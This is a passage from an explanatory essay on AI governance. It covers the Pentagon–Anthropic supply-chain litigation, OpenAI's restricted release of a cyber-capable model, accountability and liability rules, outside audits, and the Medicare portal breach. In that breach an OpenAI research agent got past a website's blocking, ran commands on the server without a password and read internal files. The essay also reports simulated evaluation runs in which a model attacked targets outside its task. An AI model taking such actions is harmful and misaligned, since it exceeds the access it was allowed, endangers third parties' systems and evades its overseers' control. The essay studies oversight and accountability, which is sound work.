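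Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges also relied on past cases in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority feared that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

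The two courts described the technology differently. Lin treated the Pentagon's usage policy as a promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic could enforce it by training the next model to refuse. These descriptions can both be accurate, since a company that cannot change an installed model still decides how to train its replacement. The main question is whether the Pentagon would notice a new refusal before relying on the model. Testing would probably reveal a model that refused to discuss targets at all, but it might miss one that refused only in a rare situation, such as when an aircraft near a warship stopped responding to radio calls.

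However, the evidence that this had happened was thin. Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the best-documented case involved a health agency using the wrong version of Claude. Michael told the San Francisco court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

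Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not apply to an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the defence secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggest that, on this reading, a transport company that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection might count as a risk, as might a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a customer over unpaid bills.

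The majority relied on the wording of the law. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and a system that will not fire is just as useless when its developer meant well. But if motive is irrelevant, almost every supplier counts as manipulating its product, because every design decision affects what the product will do. Suppliers' protection then depends almost entirely on the requirements to show a national security risk and consider milder measures, and the majority did not apply those requirements strictly.

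### Why the courts disagreed

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Government action under review | One designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The other designation |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose the kind of risk the law describes? | No, because it acted openly and nobody had grounds to expect sabotage | Yes, because training in restrictions counts as manipulation |
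| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

The different laws explain the disagreement over whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. A judge could accept that Anthropic had manipulated Claude in the broad sense of the 2018 law and still find that it was not an adversary under the older law.

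They do not explain the disagreement over free speech. The judges in both cases considered largely the same dispute but reached opposite views of why the Pentagon acted. Lin was reviewing more government actions, including the angry public announcements, which made a punitive motive easier to see. But the same official issued both designations in the same week, so it would be odd if he had issued one to punish Anthropic's speech and the other only because of a contract term. The courts also treated urgency differently. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the approaching war with Iran, while Lin noted that Michael was still trying to reach a deal.

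Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or how far US law allows the government to use AI to analyse Americans' data. The courts also did not question the Pentagon's right to use another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer conceded this right in May, when he told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply not buy the model. Even if Anthropic won completely, therefore, the ruling would protect it from the label but would not put its two exclusions into any Pentagon contract.

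For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic remains unlawful. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

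Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

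### The government's case

The Pentagon's supporters start with accountability for war. Voters can remove a president, but not the head of a company whose contract restricts how the military uses its AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". If Claude refused a lawful order and soldiers died, Congress would question Hegseth about a restriction he had not wanted.

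Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to suppliers of critical software keeping control over its lawful military uses.

The wording of the exclusions could add to the uncertainty. Suppose a base uses Claude to sort radar signals, and another system shoots down whatever Claude labels as an attacking drone. Someone has to decide whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. In a statement for the lawsuit, Michael said that Anthropic told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call in real time if it needed an exception. Because the statement was for the lawsuit, he had an interest in making the demand sound unreasonable. But if his account is accurate,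 he had good reason to object, because there is no time to call a supplier while a drone is approaching.

The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers. An operation might use software from five companies, each with two exclusions. Officers would have ten clauses to interpret, and a use that complied with nine could still breach the tenth.

Even so, "veto" is a misleading word for what Anthropic had. A veto blocks a decision whatever the other side does, but the Pentagon could carry out any operation it liked with a different model or with none. The word would fit better if the armed forces depended so heavily on Claude that they could not switch quickly. The six-month phase-out suggests some dependence, but a buyer can reduce that risk by keeping a second supplier ready.

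It is also unclear how much the Pentagon would have given up by accepting the exclusions. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman's statement in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The spokesman had not ruled out everything that Anthropic wanted to exclude, because a weapon could choose its own target and still have had human involvement when an officer launched it.

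The argument about accountability is weaker for secret programmes, because voters cannot punish an official for surveillance they do not know about. Even at its strongest, the government's case justifies only ending the contract, not ordering a bootmaker to stop using Claude. The government's own lawyers conceded that there was no legal basis for that order.

### The developer's case

Anthropic's first argument was that it knew what Claude could not do. Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how the models behave and where they fail, not on second-guessing the Pentagon about military operations. Similarly, a manufacturer can say its ladder holds 100 kilograms without claiming to know more about roofing than its customers.

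This argument supports excluding autonomous weapons only while the model is unreliable. If a later version of Claude identified targets better than soldiers did, Anthropic would need a different reason to object. The Pentagon also tests the models and knows more than Anthropic about the conditions in which it would use them. A warning from the developer, backed by its test results, might therefore work almost as well as a ban, provided officials had to record their reasons for ignoring it.

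The case for excluding mass surveillance is different, and it gets stronger as technology improves. Suppose a government agency lawfully holds scattered records on a million people. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to assemble one person's profile, profiling everyone would take more than 333,000 hours, or a year's work for about 185 people. The labour required protects most people from scrutiny even though no law does. Software that can assemble the profiles overnight removes that protection, and the practice is still lawful because no legislator had thought it feasible. Cigna's patients lost a similar protection when software made small claims cheap to deny.

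Laws can fall behind in this way, but it does not follow that a developer should fill the gap. Another developer, whose owners disliked welfare spending, could forbid a benefits office to use its software to find people who were being paid too little. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was entitled to set its limits has to decide whether that company would also be entitled to set its own.

One answer is that both companies may refuse, because nobody has to sell a product for every use. On this view, a developer may refuse even if its judgment is wrong, because the customer is not owed the product and can buy from another supplier. This is persuasive when there are several comparable suppliers, but would be much less so if only one company had a system that could do something vital, such as defending hospitals against cyberattacks.

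But the competition that makes a refusal fair also makes it ineffective. Hegseth told Anthropic that it had many competitors, and one of them announced a deal within hours of the break. Anthropic's exclusion does not protect a person whom the government wants to watch if the government can use another company's model instead. A refusal protects people only if most of the capable developers hold to it, or if it persuades others to act.

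The people whom an exclusion protects also have no say in it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private negotiations, and no American who might come under surveillance was there to argue for keeping them. It kept the last two, and expected the government's measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars as a result. Another company, or the same one under different management, might have given those up as well. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's warning that other US firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the company is right, fewer firms will refuse them.

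### Limiting a model at release

A developer can also decide who gets a capability before any customer has signed a contract. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI began releasing two days after the announcement refuses advanced cyber requests.

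Tests gave some support to this caution. The Next Web reported on an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. These attacks were all simulated, so the figures do not measure how often Astra would do the same on a real network.

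OpenAI wrote the rule, judged that Astra met it and limited access accordingly. A hospital that wants to use the full capabilities to look for weaknesses in its own network can ask OpenAI for access or try another model. Another hospital, whose systems might be harmed by a trusted tester's mistake, has no obvious part in the decision. It cannot see who the testers are or object to one of them. The White House accord that OpenAI signed later that month provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

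It is reasonable to let the developer act first. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it began releasing the model 27 days later. Few legislatures could have passed a law in that time, and no outsider knew the model as well. But the need for speed justifies only a temporary decision. A regulator could review the limits a few months later, hear from organisations that had been refused access and from those at risk, and then widen or narrow access. OpenAI plans to expand access through a programme called Daybreak, so the first list of users is not meant to be final.

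The D.C. Circuit's ruling could complicate such limits. If building restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the reason, a version of Astra that refuses cyber requests might also count as manipulated if the Pentagon bought it and wanted those requests answered. OpenAI could avoid the problem by giving the Pentagon an unrestricted version. The Pentagon, its most powerful customer, would then decide who may use the capability instead of OpenAI, and still no one else could object.

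### Leaving it to legislatures

A third view is that elected lawmakers, not a company or the Pentagon, should decide which uses of AI are off limits to a government. A law against mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, so the Pentagon could not escape the ban by replacing Claude. The ban would not depend on how much revenue a company was willing to lose. People who disagreed with it could argue against it in public and vote for someone who promised to repeal it.

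Without such a law, the judges in the court cases had to apply rules from 2010 and 2018, written mainly with sabotaged equipment in mind, to a company that had openly told its customer what its product was not for. Much of the outcome depended on the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate", which doesn't help anyone decide whether a government should be able to profile a million of its citizens.

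Congress could write rules for disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. It could define which forms of surveillance require a warrant even when the government already holds the data. It could require suppliers to disclose every restriction they build into a model, so that commanders know the limits before relying on the system. And it could reserve the supply-chain label for suppliers that deceive the government or serve its enemies. If a supplier openly disagreed over terms, the Pentagon would buy elsewhere. Under those rules, the Pentagon and Anthropic could have parted in February without a lawsuit, and the limit on surveillance would have applied to the next supplier too.

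Lawmakers may choose weaker limits than a developer would. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would let autonomous weapons attack without a person approving each strike, which is close to what Anthropic refused to allow. If Congress adopts this provision, those who want legislatures to set the limits have to accept it, at least as a rule for the government. But a statute that permits a use of AI could still let developers refuse to sell their systems for that use, just as doctors can decline to take part in some lawful procedures.

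Legislation is slow, and vague wording, such as "appropriate" human judgment, can leave the decision to the body the law was supposed to restrain. A ban on secret surveillance is hard to enforce because the people under surveillance do not know they have a reason to sue. To enforce one, Congress would need to give inspectors access to the surveillance system's records.

Developers sell in many countries, including some whose legislatures cannot restrain the government. Where a ruler controls parliament and the courts, a company's refusal to sell may be the only limit left on how the ruler uses its system. That is a reason to protect a developer's right to refuse even where good laws exist, because a company that its own government can punish for refusing is less likely to refuse other governments.

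## Holding the decision-maker to account afterwards

An AI system will make some mistakes no matter who sets its limits. Suppose a benefits office stops a claimant's payments because its software attributed his brother's salary to him. To hold the office to account, he needs a record of what happened, a named person responsible for the system, an outside body that can demand reasons, and a consequence if the reasons are bad. Each depends on the others. A tribunal can learn little without a record, and its ruling won't achieve much if officials can ignore it, as they did during Australia's Robodebt scheme.

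### What a record has to contain

The office's log for the case might read "Recommendation: stop. Approved. User 17, 14:32." An investigator could use it to prove that someone clicked "approve" from the caseworker's account, but not to tell whether the caseworker had seen the name on the bank account or had time to look for it. A more useful record would contain the following.

| Item | Entry in this case | What it helps to establish |
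|---|---|---|
| Software | Version 4.2, score 0.93, threshold 0.9 | Whether an update or a change of threshold affected the result |
| What the screen displayed | A monthly salary, without the account holder's name | Whether the caseworker could have noticed the mistake |
| Other evidence the office held | A letter from the claimant, scanned but not yet attached to the file | Whether the office had the right information and failed to pass it on |
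| What the caseworker did | Kept the file open for 2 minutes 50 seconds and did not open the bank records | How closely she checked |
| Her workload | 160 files that day | Whether she had time to check more closely |
| Her options and reason | Could approve, reject or request a document; wrote "salary in March" | Whether she had a real choice, and why she made it |
| Owner | The director, who approved the threshold and the staffing | Who has to explain the arrangement |
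| Aftermath | Payment stopped on 1 April and restored on 20 May | What the mistake cost the claimant |

The caseworker looks careless in the short log, but the longer one shifts most of the blame to whoever left the name off the screen and gave her 160 files to approve in an eight-hour day.

Even a full record has gaps, because a computer can log that the decision-maker opened a document but not that she read it. Her written reason is more reliable if she gave it at the time, since after a complaint she may remember the case in a way that makes her look good. The office should ask for a reason whether she approves or rejects. If only rejections need one, approving takes less work, which gives her a further incentive to approve.

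The office has to keep these records long enough for someone to use them. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, but a claimant may get a demand for repayment a year after the decision. The office should also keep the old version of the software so that staff can rerun a disputed case.

Agencies also often fail to record the reasons for their rules, which makes it hard for parliaments to question those reasons. Australia's national auditor found that Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, had stopped matching data under a 1990 law and was following voluntary guidelines instead. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the auditor found "no documented rationale or legal advice" for the change.

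### A named owner

The UK has tried to make sure that individuals can be held accountable for decisions in finance. After the 2008 banking crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers could escape blame by saying they had not known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, makes both excuses harder to use.

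Each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business she is responsible for. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of who is responsible for what, so that regulators can look for gaps. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her for not taking the steps to prevent it that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove that she did not take them. Parliament originally required the manager to prove that she had, but removed that requirement before it took effect.

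At the benefits office, the director's statement would cover the software, the threshold and the number of reviewers. Reasonable steps might include testing the software on self-employed people's files before putting it into use for them, having staff recheck a sample of files each month, and acting on complaints that three minutes per file was too little. If she did all this and an unforeseeable fault still cut off 50 people, she would owe them an explanation but would not deserve a penalty. If caseworkers had warned her twice about the fault and she had done nothing, she would deserve a penalty.

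One case under the regime raised problems similar to those of buying AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its main IT supplier, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A benefits director who accepted an AI developer's accuracy figures without testing them would have made a similar mistake.

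The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator favourable answers, and there was no comparable group of banks without the regime. Public fines against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that managers now take more care or that they face little risk of punishment. Managers probably put some of the extra care into paperwork that would help them defend themselves later.

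Naming a director is still better than leaving a caseworker to take the blame for software they have little control over, because the director can hire reviewers, change the threshold or stop using the software. But an office could name someone without those powers, so a regulator would need to check that the named owner controls the budget and the contract.

### Who pays for the harm

Whether the claimant is compensated depends on liability law, not on whether the director is fined. Liability law also affects whether a reviewer dares to disagree with the AI system.

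The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. If a system is so complex that proving this would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the person shows that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

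The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. A patient could claim if faulty software caused a doctor to give the wrong dose. The rules do not cover purely financial loss, so our claimant could not use them to recover his lost benefit. He would have to rely on an appeal, a complaint or a claim under national law.

Where the rules do apply, the developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that a nurse should have caught the mistake. It may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital, but adding a token reviewer would not protect it from the patient's claim.

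A second EU proposal would have helped people whose claims required proof of fault. The European Commission's 2022 draft AI liability directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. But the draft did not cover cases in which AI only advised a person who then made the decision. In 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so fault-based claims are left to each country's own law.

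Doctors in England face a different test. They are generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way and that body's view stands up to logical scrutiny. Whether a doctor followed or overrode an AI system therefore does not by itself determine whether they were negligent. However, as more doctors rely on a tool, a doctor who ignores it may find it harder to show that responsible colleagues would have done the same.

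Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding an AI's advice can be legally risky. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults descriptions of a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were less exposed to blame than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar protection.

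In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants read a short description of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided against the radiologist when the AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Real juries, who hear experts from both sides, may judge differently.

Liability might discourage doctors from overriding an AI even when doing so would help patients. Suppose that in some group of difficult cases, 5 in 100 patients come to harm if the doctor agrees with the AI, and 4 in 100 if she disagrees. If every harmed patient sued and won at the rates in the experiment, agreeing would lead to 2.5 successful claims per 100 patients (5 × 50%) and disagreeing to 2.9 (4 × 73%). The doctor would therefore face fewer successful claims if she agreed with the AI, even though more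 of her patients would be harmed. A hospital could reduce this pressure by promising to support doctors who record a sensible reason for disagreeing.

| Rule | Who pays | Likely effect on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| New EU product liability rules | The developer, if a defective product injures someone | Little direct pressure to follow or override, but the developer gains less from having her there to blame |
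| Withdrawn EU proposal | Whoever was at fault, with easier proof if no person made the decision | Organisations would have had a reason to keep her approval even if she could not realistically override |
| Professional negligence | The clinician, or more often an employer or insurer | Overriding feels risky when the AI recommends the usual treatment |
| The benefits office repays wrongly stopped income | The office | She does whatever her managers reward |

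A caseworker is unlikely to face a personal lawsuit, so her supervisor's reaction matters more to her than liability law does. If the office had to pay compensation on top of the missing benefit, and charged it to the department that set the threshold, managers would have a reason to welcome justified overrides. Some British MPs think existing remedies fall short. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a chapter on liability and redress, and Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists inadequate arrangements for both among the ten weaknesses the MPs identified.

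### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of a public model. When the website blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

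The harm was minor, but the incident tested each part of accountability. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request. The dates are in Australian time, so some reports put the breach on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
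|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opened non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it | 92 |
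| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answered to a parliamentary committee | 109 |

OpenAI had kept enough records to find the breach almost two months later, while reviewing what its agents had done. It then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and it sent the news to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

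The government was also slow to pass on the news. Officials rated the incident "low" in impact and wrote in a briefing that it had no regulatory implications. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, which would have delayed public scrutiny of both the agency and OpenAI. But the prospect of being questioned can help. In one message, a representative of the minister suggested informing the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

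The national auditor found that between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in and apologised, saying OpenAI should have warned those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The committee could therefore demand reasons only because OpenAI had chosen to report itself. The company had no duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach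 reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The publicity seems to have changed how OpenAI behaves. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, about a week before the hearing. He credits new alarms that go off during training, so the publicity was not the only cause.

OpenAI received no legal penalty. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of news reports, says that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. If that is right, the government launched a review into whether its laws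 were adequate without taking the ordinary step of reporting the breach to the police, which might have tested those laws.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of that review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible new crime, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The test resembles the one for British bank managers, but it would apply to the company, so an Australian law would still need to name a person responsible within the company.

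None of this is in force. The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations are for officials to consider reporting rules and do not set any.

HeadTopics also reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report on time. This makes sense for breaches that nobody else would find. Suppose a regulator discovers one hidden breach in ten and fines the company $10 million. Hiding a breach then costs $1 million on average, so a company that reports one and still pays $10 million is worse off for reporting it. To avoid this, the regulator could fine companies much less for breaches they report promptly, much more for those they conceal, or both.

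### Outside auditors

Parliament learned about the Medicare breach from the company responsible for it. Regular outside audits could make the public less dependent on a developer's honesty. The United States now has both compulsory and voluntary forms of these audits.

The voluntary one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

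- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess the same controls
- have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

This makes someone responsible for the controls, and directors who receive a critical report can't easily say later that they knew nothing. But the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings or warn the people its model has harmed. If OpenAI's agent had broken into the Medicare website in October instead of June, the company could have kept all four commitments without telling Australia about it.

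The companies also have a lot of control over the audit. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, there is no single method of testing, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but her question is fair. The same question arose in US corporate accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed, and in 2002 Congress created a body to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The accord has no such body for AI auditors.

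Illinois requires large AI developers to have outside audits. The legal duty matters most when a company would rather not be audited, such as after a bad report. A developer covered by the law would be breaking it if it dropped its auditor, whereas a company that had only signed the accord would face nothing worse than criticism. The accord itself states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

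A compulsory audit may still not be thorough. If an auditor checks only whether a developer follows its own safety policy, a developer with a weak policy can pass. The auditor also needs enough access to find problems that the company has missed. OpenAI said its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If 100 runs in a billion involved a break-in, an auditor who read 10,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one. She would learn more by staging break-ins in a safe copy of the system and counting how many the company's alarms detected, as the benefits office can plant errors to test its caseworkers.

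The British MPs want a public regulator to have final authority, with legal powers to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, stop dangerous training and suspend services. They also want incident reporting to be mandatory, and ministers who answer to Parliament to decide which risks are acceptable. These are a committee's recommendations, which the government can reject. If Parliament adopted them, an auditor who found a break-in could report it to a regulator able to make the developer act, and the agency whose website the agent had entered would not have to wait for an email to learn about it.
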